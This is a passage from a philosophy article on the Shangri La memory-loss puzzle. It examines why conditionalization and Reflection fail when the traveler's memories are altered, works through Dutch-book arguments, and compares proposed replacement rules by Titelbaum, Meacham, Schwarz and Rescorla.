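| Heads | about to leave | sees the Mountains | remembers the Mountains |
| Tails | about to leave | sees the Sea | remembers the Mountains |

The final states are the same but the middle ones differ, so perfect recall fails, even in the heads history, where the Mountain traveler forgets nothing. If the guardians left the Sea traveler's memories alone, the second row would end in "remembers the Sea" and perfect recall would be restored, with no change to the first row. Perfect recall in this sense is a property of the whole set of possible histories, so we can't tell whether a person has it by examining her memory in the actual history alone.

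Halpern's theorem explains why Reflection fails for the traveler, but it doesn't show that a person who lacks perfect recall in this sense is irrational, and Halpern offers no further argument for that. He regards imperfect recall as the norm for people and computers.

### Buying high and selling low

A more concrete worry is that the traveler will lose money. Philosophers often defend rules for credences with a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though a person finds each one acceptable when it is offered. Van Fraassen used a Dutch book to defend Reflection, and one is easy to construct for Shangri La because the traveler knows exactly what her later credence will be.

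On the Mountain road, a bookie offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She is certain that it did, so she buys the ticket for $0.90. In Shangri La she thinks the ticket is worth $0.50, so she accepts the bookie's offer to buy it back for $0.60. She has lost $0.30 however the coin landed, and she could have predicted this loss while she was still on the road.

The traveler might not accept the second offer, though. On the Sea road, she would have known the ticket was worthless and would never have paid $0.90 for it. So if she finds it in her pocket in Shangri La, she can infer that she came by the Mountains and refuse to sell. The offer also reveals her route if the bookie makes it only to people who came by the Mountains. The trick works only if her dealings with the bookie look the same to her in Shangri La whichever route she took. To arrange this, the bookie might keep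 the tickets himself and settle up after she leaves, and the guardians would have to give the Sea traveler a false memory of buying one.

The bookie must then make the Sea traveler the same offer in Shangri La. This requirement is also fair. Halpern, following Christopher Hitchcock, stresses that a bookie in these arguments should know no more than the person he bets against, since anyone can lose money to a better-informed opponent. A bookie who had gone through the guardians' treatment couldn't base his offers on the route taken.

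Suppose, then, that in Shangri La he pays her $0.60, whichever route she took, for a promise to give him $1 if the coin landed heads. Her gains and losses are as follows.

| | Mountain route | Sea route |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought on the road | +$0.10 | none |
| Promise sold in Shangri La | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.30 | +$0.60 |

Before the toss, her expected gain is $0.15. Adjusting the prices or adding more bets on the coin wouldn't let the bookie guarantee her a loss. While traveling either route, she knows how the coin landed, so no bet she accepts then can lose her money. The remaining bets, which she makes before the toss or in Shangri La, are the same on both routes. Let them pay her a total of x if the coin landed heads and y if it landed tails. She accepts them at a credence of 1/2 in heads, so x/2 + y/2 is at least 0. Therefore x and y can't both be negative, and she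 avoids a loss on at least one route.

So a bookie who can't tell the routes apart in Shangri La has no guaranteed profit over the whole experiment. He has a guaranteed profit if we start counting on the Mountain road, where the traveler has already ruled out tails. A defender of conditionalization will say that this is the right place to start, because the change from Cr1 to Cr2 begins there.

Foreseeing the loss doesn't help her either. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that a person who foresees a Dutch book will decline the first bet. That works if the bookie only wants to buy back the original ticket. If he will ask for a new promise instead, declining the ticket on the Mountain road leaves her worse off, because she gives up a sure gain of $0.10 and still loses $0.40 in Shangri La.

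The loss depends on her credence actually falling. If she foresees the fall but is still certain of heads in Shangri La, she turns down the $0.60 and keeps her $0.10 profit. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes a related objection to van Fraassen's general argument. The bookie has to make his last offer if and only if the person's later credence is r, so he is certain to profit only if he can't be mistaken about her credence. Without that assumption, Rescorla argues, someone who violates Reflection but conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss, while someone who updates by a different rule can still face one.

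Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt, the suspicion that one is or will be incoherent. The test is how the bets that a person's actual credences support would turn out in every possible situation, including situations where her credences are different. If the bets lose in all of them, she is incoherent. If they lose only where she has the credences in question, the Dutch book may reveal nothing worse than self-doubt. For example, believing both A and not-A is incoherent because the two can't both be true, while believing that one holds both beliefs is self-doubt and may be accurate.

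By this test, the traveler shows self-doubt when she violates Reflection on the road, because she correctly expects to depart from conditionalization. Briggs sees nothing wrong with self-doubt when a person has reason to think incoherence is inevitable or advisable, and gives the threat of undetectable memory-wiping in Shangri La as an example.

The fall itself does worse, because buying the ticket for $0.90 and selling it for $0.60 loses $0.30 whether the coin landed heads or tails. By the same test, then, her credences on the road and in Shangri La are jointly incoherent. This would not trouble Christensen, who thinks that beliefs held at different times no more need to cohere than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs replies that nobody could reason or plan without some coherence over time, and that a rational person's earlier and later beliefs should cohere better than those of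 two strangers. That is plausible in general, but the traveler's two prices differ because she knew the result of the toss when she bought the ticket and no longer knew it when she sold it.

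## What rule could replace conditionalization here?

Conditionalization can't raise Cr1(tails) from 0, so a rule that gives the traveler credence 1/2 in heads on arrival must base that credence on something other than Cr1.

### Going back to starting credences

The simplest replacement begins again from scratch each time. Suppose the traveler has starting credences S, also called ur-priors, which take none of her evidence into account. At any time t, her credence in A should be

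Cr_t(A) = S(A | E_t),

where E_t is all the evidence she has at t.

The rule gives the same credences in heads as Arntzenius does: 1/2 before the toss (on evidence E0), 1 on the Mountain road (E1) and 1/2 in Shangri La (E2). E1 includes her seeing the Mountains, but E2 includes only the guardians' plan and her uninformative memories.

This rule agrees with conditionalization as long as she only gains evidence. If she learns F and loses nothing, S(A | E and F) equals her previous credence in A given F. The two rules differ only when she loses evidence, because she then conditions S on less than before.

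The rule gives a credence of 1/2 only on the disputed assumption that her evidence on arrival is how things now seem to her, rather than the fact that she saw the Mountains.

It also assumes that S stays fixed throughout her life. Meacham calls such a fixed set of credences an epistemic kernel. He thinks rules of this kind work well for strange and dramatic changes because they don't depend on continuity between moments. For the same reason, they don't fit easily with intuitions about how a person's beliefs at different times should be related. He points out that a person may have no more access to her kernel than to her past credences. Someone who rejects conditionalization because the traveler can't consult her past should therefore be uneasy about S too, unless only one set of starting credences is rational.

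The rule extends easily to memories that are unreliable in a known way. Suppose the guardians' equipment is faulty. Travelers who come by the Mountains arrive with Mountain memories with chance 0.8 and Sea memories with chance 0.2. Travelers who come by the Sea arrive with Mountain memories with chance 0.3 and Sea memories with chance 0.7. Then

S(heads | Mountain memories) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 8/11, or about 0.73,

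S(heads | Sea memories) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 2/9, or about 0.22.

The traveler treats her memory as she would a thermometer with known error rates. In Arntzenius's story, she is certain to have Mountain memories whichever route she takes, so they leave her credence that she came by the Mountains at 1/2. If she could have them only after traveling by the Mountains, they would raise it to 1. If she instead had a 0.8 chance of Mountain memories after the Mountains and a 0.3 chance after the Sea, then before the toss she would have a 0.55 chance of ending up with a credence of 8/11 and a 0.45 chance of ending up with 2/9. The average, weighted by those chances, is 1/2, so she can't expect her unreliable memory to raise or lower her credence on average.

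Katja Grace argues that the case involves only conditioning if we treat a person as a series of momentary agents, each of whom conditions the same prior on whatever she can infer from her connections to the others. Usually each agent can trust the one before her completely, so the series looks like a single agent who keeps updating. But the agent in Shangri La might be the successor of one who saw the Mountains or one who saw the Sea, so she has less to condition on and her credence spreads.

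Grace is right that each credence comes from the prior by conditioning. But the rule that Arntzenius criticized connects Cr2 with Cr1, and conditioning cannot turn Cr1 into Cr2. Grace can keep the word "conditionalization" only by giving up the idea that the traveler's earlier certainty constrains her directly. The traveler's past opinions become one more source of information, which she can use only as far as she can now tell what they were. Grace accepts that what a momentary agent should believe then depends on the agent's prior and the possibilities it covers.

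### Conditionalization in both directions

Michael Titelbaum's rule, Generalized Conditionalization, gives 1/2 without any starting credences, by comparing the credences a person actually has at different times. In *Unlearning What You Have Learned* (2007), Titelbaum used Shangri La to show that standard Bayesian models fail when people lose information, and proposed the rule to deal with this. He developed it in his 2013 book, *Quitting Certainties*.

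Take an earlier and a later time. Let G be the conjunction of the certainties she has gained in between, and L the conjunction of those she has lost. If she has gained or lost none, the letter stands for a logical truth. The rule, as Smith (2013), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, sets it out, is

Cr_later(A | L) = Cr_earlier(A | G),

provided Cr_earlier(G) and Cr_later(L) are both above 0.

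If she has lost no certainties, the rule is ordinary conditionalization on G. If she has gained none, it requires that conditioning her new credences on what she lost give back her old ones. Wilson (2014), reviewing the same book, explains the motivation, which Titelbaum calls suppositional consistency. A person who is certain of one thing and supposes another should have the same opinions as if she supposed the first and were certain of the second.

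Now compare the road with arrival. The traveler has lost her certainty in heads. She has gained nothing relevant, since she already knew that she would arrive with Mountain memories. The rule therefore requires

Cr2(A | heads) = Cr1(A).

If A is heads, both sides equal 1 whatever Cr2(heads) is, so the comparison doesn't constrain her credence in heads, but it does constrain others. For example, if on the road her credence in snow the next day was 0.7, then in Shangri La her credence in snow should still be 0.7 on the supposition that the coin landed heads.

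Comparing the start with arrival gives a different result. As far as the coin is concerned, she is certain of the same things at both times, namely the plan and that she will have Mountain memories in Shangri La. G and L are both trivial, so

Cr2(heads) = Cr0(heads) = 1/2.

In another review of *Quitting Certainties*, D'Alfonso (2014) reports the same result, that the rule no longer implies Cr2(heads) = 1 but does imply Cr2(heads) = Cr0(heads). The traveller will also have learned other things on the way, perhaps that her boots leak, but these don't matter if her credence in heads given leaky boots was also 1/2 before the toss. With the faulty equipment, her certainty that she has Mountain memories is new and relevant, so the comparison gives Cr0(heads | Mountain memories) = 8/11, which agrees with the starting-credence rule.

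Wilson notes that the two approaches are essentially equivalent if each body of evidence permits only one set of credences. Titelbaum takes no position on that assumption. Without it, his rule needs a suitable earlier time for the comparison. If the traveler had always been certain of heads, there would be no such time, and the rule would not determine her new credence in heads.

Smith's main objection concerns gradual forgetting. He imagines rolling a six, being certain of it, and forgetting the result within a year. Titelbaum's rule handles complete forgetting well, since it returns his credence in a six to 1/6. But memories usually fade gradually, so suppose his credence first slips from 1 to 0.99. The six is no longer among his certainties, so if his other relevant certainties are the same as before the roll, the rule requires his credence to fall to 1/6 immediately. Titelbaum could reply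 that Smith is still certain that he *seems* to remember a six, but that certainty can fade too, which raises the same problem.

This objection doesn't affect the verdict on Shangri La, where the change happens all at once, but it would affect a version in which the traveler's confidence wore away over several weeks. Titelbaum concedes that his framework won't give correct requirements in every situation.

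### Averaging over possible past selves

Meacham's version of conditionalization refers only to the present. The traveler may not know what her previous credences were, but she has opinions about what they were. Her new credence in A should be an average of what conditionalization would have recommended to each of her possible past selves, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is that she was that self:

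Cr2(A) = Σ Cr2(my previous credences were p_i) × p_i(A | E),

where E is her new evidence. If she is certain what her previous credences were, and right about it, only one term remains and the formula reduces to conditionalization.

In Shangri La there are two possible past selves. On the Mountain road she would have been certain of heads, and on the Sea road she would have been certain of tails. Her evidence at the gate wouldn't have changed either opinion. So

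Cr2(heads) = Cr2(I had the Mountain credences) × 1 + Cr2(I had the Sea credences) × 0

= Cr2(I had the Mountain credences).

But she had the Mountain credences if and only if the coin landed heads. The equation therefore reduces to Cr2(heads) = Cr2(heads), which is true whether that credence is 0.01, 1/2 or 0.99.

The formula does settle nearly everything else. Suppose she would have had credence 0.7 in snow on the Mountain road and 0.2 on the Sea road. She must keep these as her credences in snow given heads and given tails, so she needs only a credence in heads to work out her credence in snow. Meacham suggests using the Principal Principle to set her credence in heads equal to the coin's known chance of heads. That gives 1/2 for heads, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 for snow.

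Meacham admits that his rule is weak. It allows a person's credences to change radically from one moment to the next, provided that they fit her evidence and her present opinions about her past. He thinks a rule that doesn't refer to the past itself can't be any stronger. The starting-credence rule and Titelbaum's rule also depend on the coin's known chance, but under those rules the chance has already shaped the credences from which the traveler works. Under Meacham's rule, she has to apply the chance in Shangri La, so she needs a reason to think that she has no better information there.

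Spohn reaches a similar position. He keeps conditionalization for learning but uses another rule for rearranging beliefs after forgetting and other changes for the worse. He also proposes that if someone thinks her present state is worse than her past one, then on the supposition that she used to have credence r in A, she should now have credence r in A. In his example, he has forgotten a dental appointment. Supposing he believed yesterday that it was next Tuesday, he should believe so now.

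Both travelers knew more on the road than they do in Shangri La. Under the principle, each traveler should be certain of heads on the supposition that she used to be certain of heads, and likewise for tails. As with Meacham's formula, this leaves her actual credence in heads open. Spohn must also assume that a person can classify every change in her credences as either an improvement or a worsening.

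### The best credence available

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, doesn't think losing information is compatible with ideal rationality, whereas Titelbaum sees no failure of rationality in mere forgetting. But Schwarz agrees that people who can't keep all their information need advice too, and he looks for that advice in one of the arguments for conditionalization.

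That argument compares dispositions to update. A disposition determines which credences a person would end up with in each situation she might be in. Some dispositions are unavailable to her because they require different responses to situations that affect her cognitive system in the same way. She should rank the available ones by how accurate she expects the resulting credences to be, using her earlier credences as weights. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalization ranks highest for an ordinary learner. Schwarz applies the same standard to people for whom conditionalization may be unavailable.

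The Mountain traveler may need such help even though nobody interferes with her memory. Schwarz makes a similar point about Sleeping Beauty, whose memory is at risk only if the coin lands tails. If the rational response depended on how the coin landed, someone with a fixed habit of becoming certain of heads would be rational whenever it landed heads, but he thinks she would be accurate only by luck. He concludes that what is rational doesn't depend on features of a situation that could easily have been different, so the possibility of interference is enough to change what Beauty should do.

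Schwarz doesn't discuss Shangri La in this paper, but his method applies to it. If the guardians' treatment is thorough, the traveler must end up in the same state whichever route she takes, so every available disposition produces a single credence c in heads. By the earlier calculation for this kind of erasure, the expected squared error before the toss is smallest when c = 1/2. Schwarz allows any strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning one on which every probability function assigns itself a higher expected accuracy than it assigns any other, and all such measures give 1/2. With the faulty equipment, her credence can depend on her memories, and the best credences in heads are 8/11 after Mountain memories and 2/9 after Sea memories.

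The application uses the traveler's credences from before the toss as the weights, but Schwarz's formula takes them from the credences a person has just before the update. On the Mountain road these are 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so c = 1 is the best choice. On the Sea road, c = 0 is best. The traveler can't follow this advice on both roads and still end up in the same state either way, so she has to assess a policy for both routes before the toss. That is a good reason to adopt the policy when she sets out. It is less clear that she has to endorse it on the Mountain road, where she knows it will make her less accurate.

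If the guardians planted only images and left her beliefs alone, she could end up certain of heads after the Mountains and certain of tails after the Sea, with an expected error of 0. Schwarz's method would then favor keeping her belief, whereas updating her starting credences on her apparent memories would still give heads a credence of 1/2.

Schwarz needs a further rule for people whose next credences may occur more than once, as Beauty's do if she wakes twice, so he averages their accuracy over those occasions. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues that this averaging gives badly wrong results. Suppose that after tails Beauty wakes on a million days, and that on all but the first two she immediately learns which day it is. The extra days reduce the weight of the two on which she is unsure, and the best credence in heads on Monday rises to about 0.999998.

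The traveler enters Shangri La only once, so her calculation needs no averaging, and Ackermans accepts that Schwarz's method reduces to ordinary expected accuracy in such cases. The problem would arise if one averaged over every occasion covered by a policy chosen before the toss, including those on the road. If the Sea route had one more stop where the traveler updated her credences, the best credence in heads on arrival would rise from 1/2 to 3/5, which is absurd. Schwarz rejects averaging over a person's whole future. Ackermans's own repair averages only over occasions that the person can't tell apart, and it also gives 1/2.

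### Limiting conditionalization to learning

Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, keeps conditionalization but restricts when it applies. His first example doesn't involve memory. Suppose someone gives credence 1/4 to a vase being blue, 1/4 to its being green and 1/2 to its being some other color. She glimpses it in dim light and moves to 0.01 for blue and 0.99 for green. She is now certain that it is blue or green, but conditionalizing on that would give blue and green 1/2 each, which is clearly wrong. The glimpse also favored green over blue, so her new certainty isn't what changed her other credences.

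Rescorla therefore adds a causal condition. A person should conditionalize on E when she becomes certain of E and that new certainty causes the other changes in her credences. At the gate, the traveler's credences change because she loses a certainty. This doesn't meet the condition, so she doesn't violate the rule by arriving with credence 1/2 in heads. Rescorla says the same about ordinary forgetting.

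This preserves conditionalization as a rule for learning, but it gives the traveler no guidance. She would also comply if she arrived with credence 0.01 in heads. Rescorla accepts that losing information requires further rules, and refers readers to Meacham and Titelbaum for attempts to supply them. His restriction also requires being selective about what counts as a cause. A person's credences depend, for example, on her not having had a concussion. If every such background condition counted as a cause, no change of credence would come from a new certainty alone, and conditionalization would never apply.
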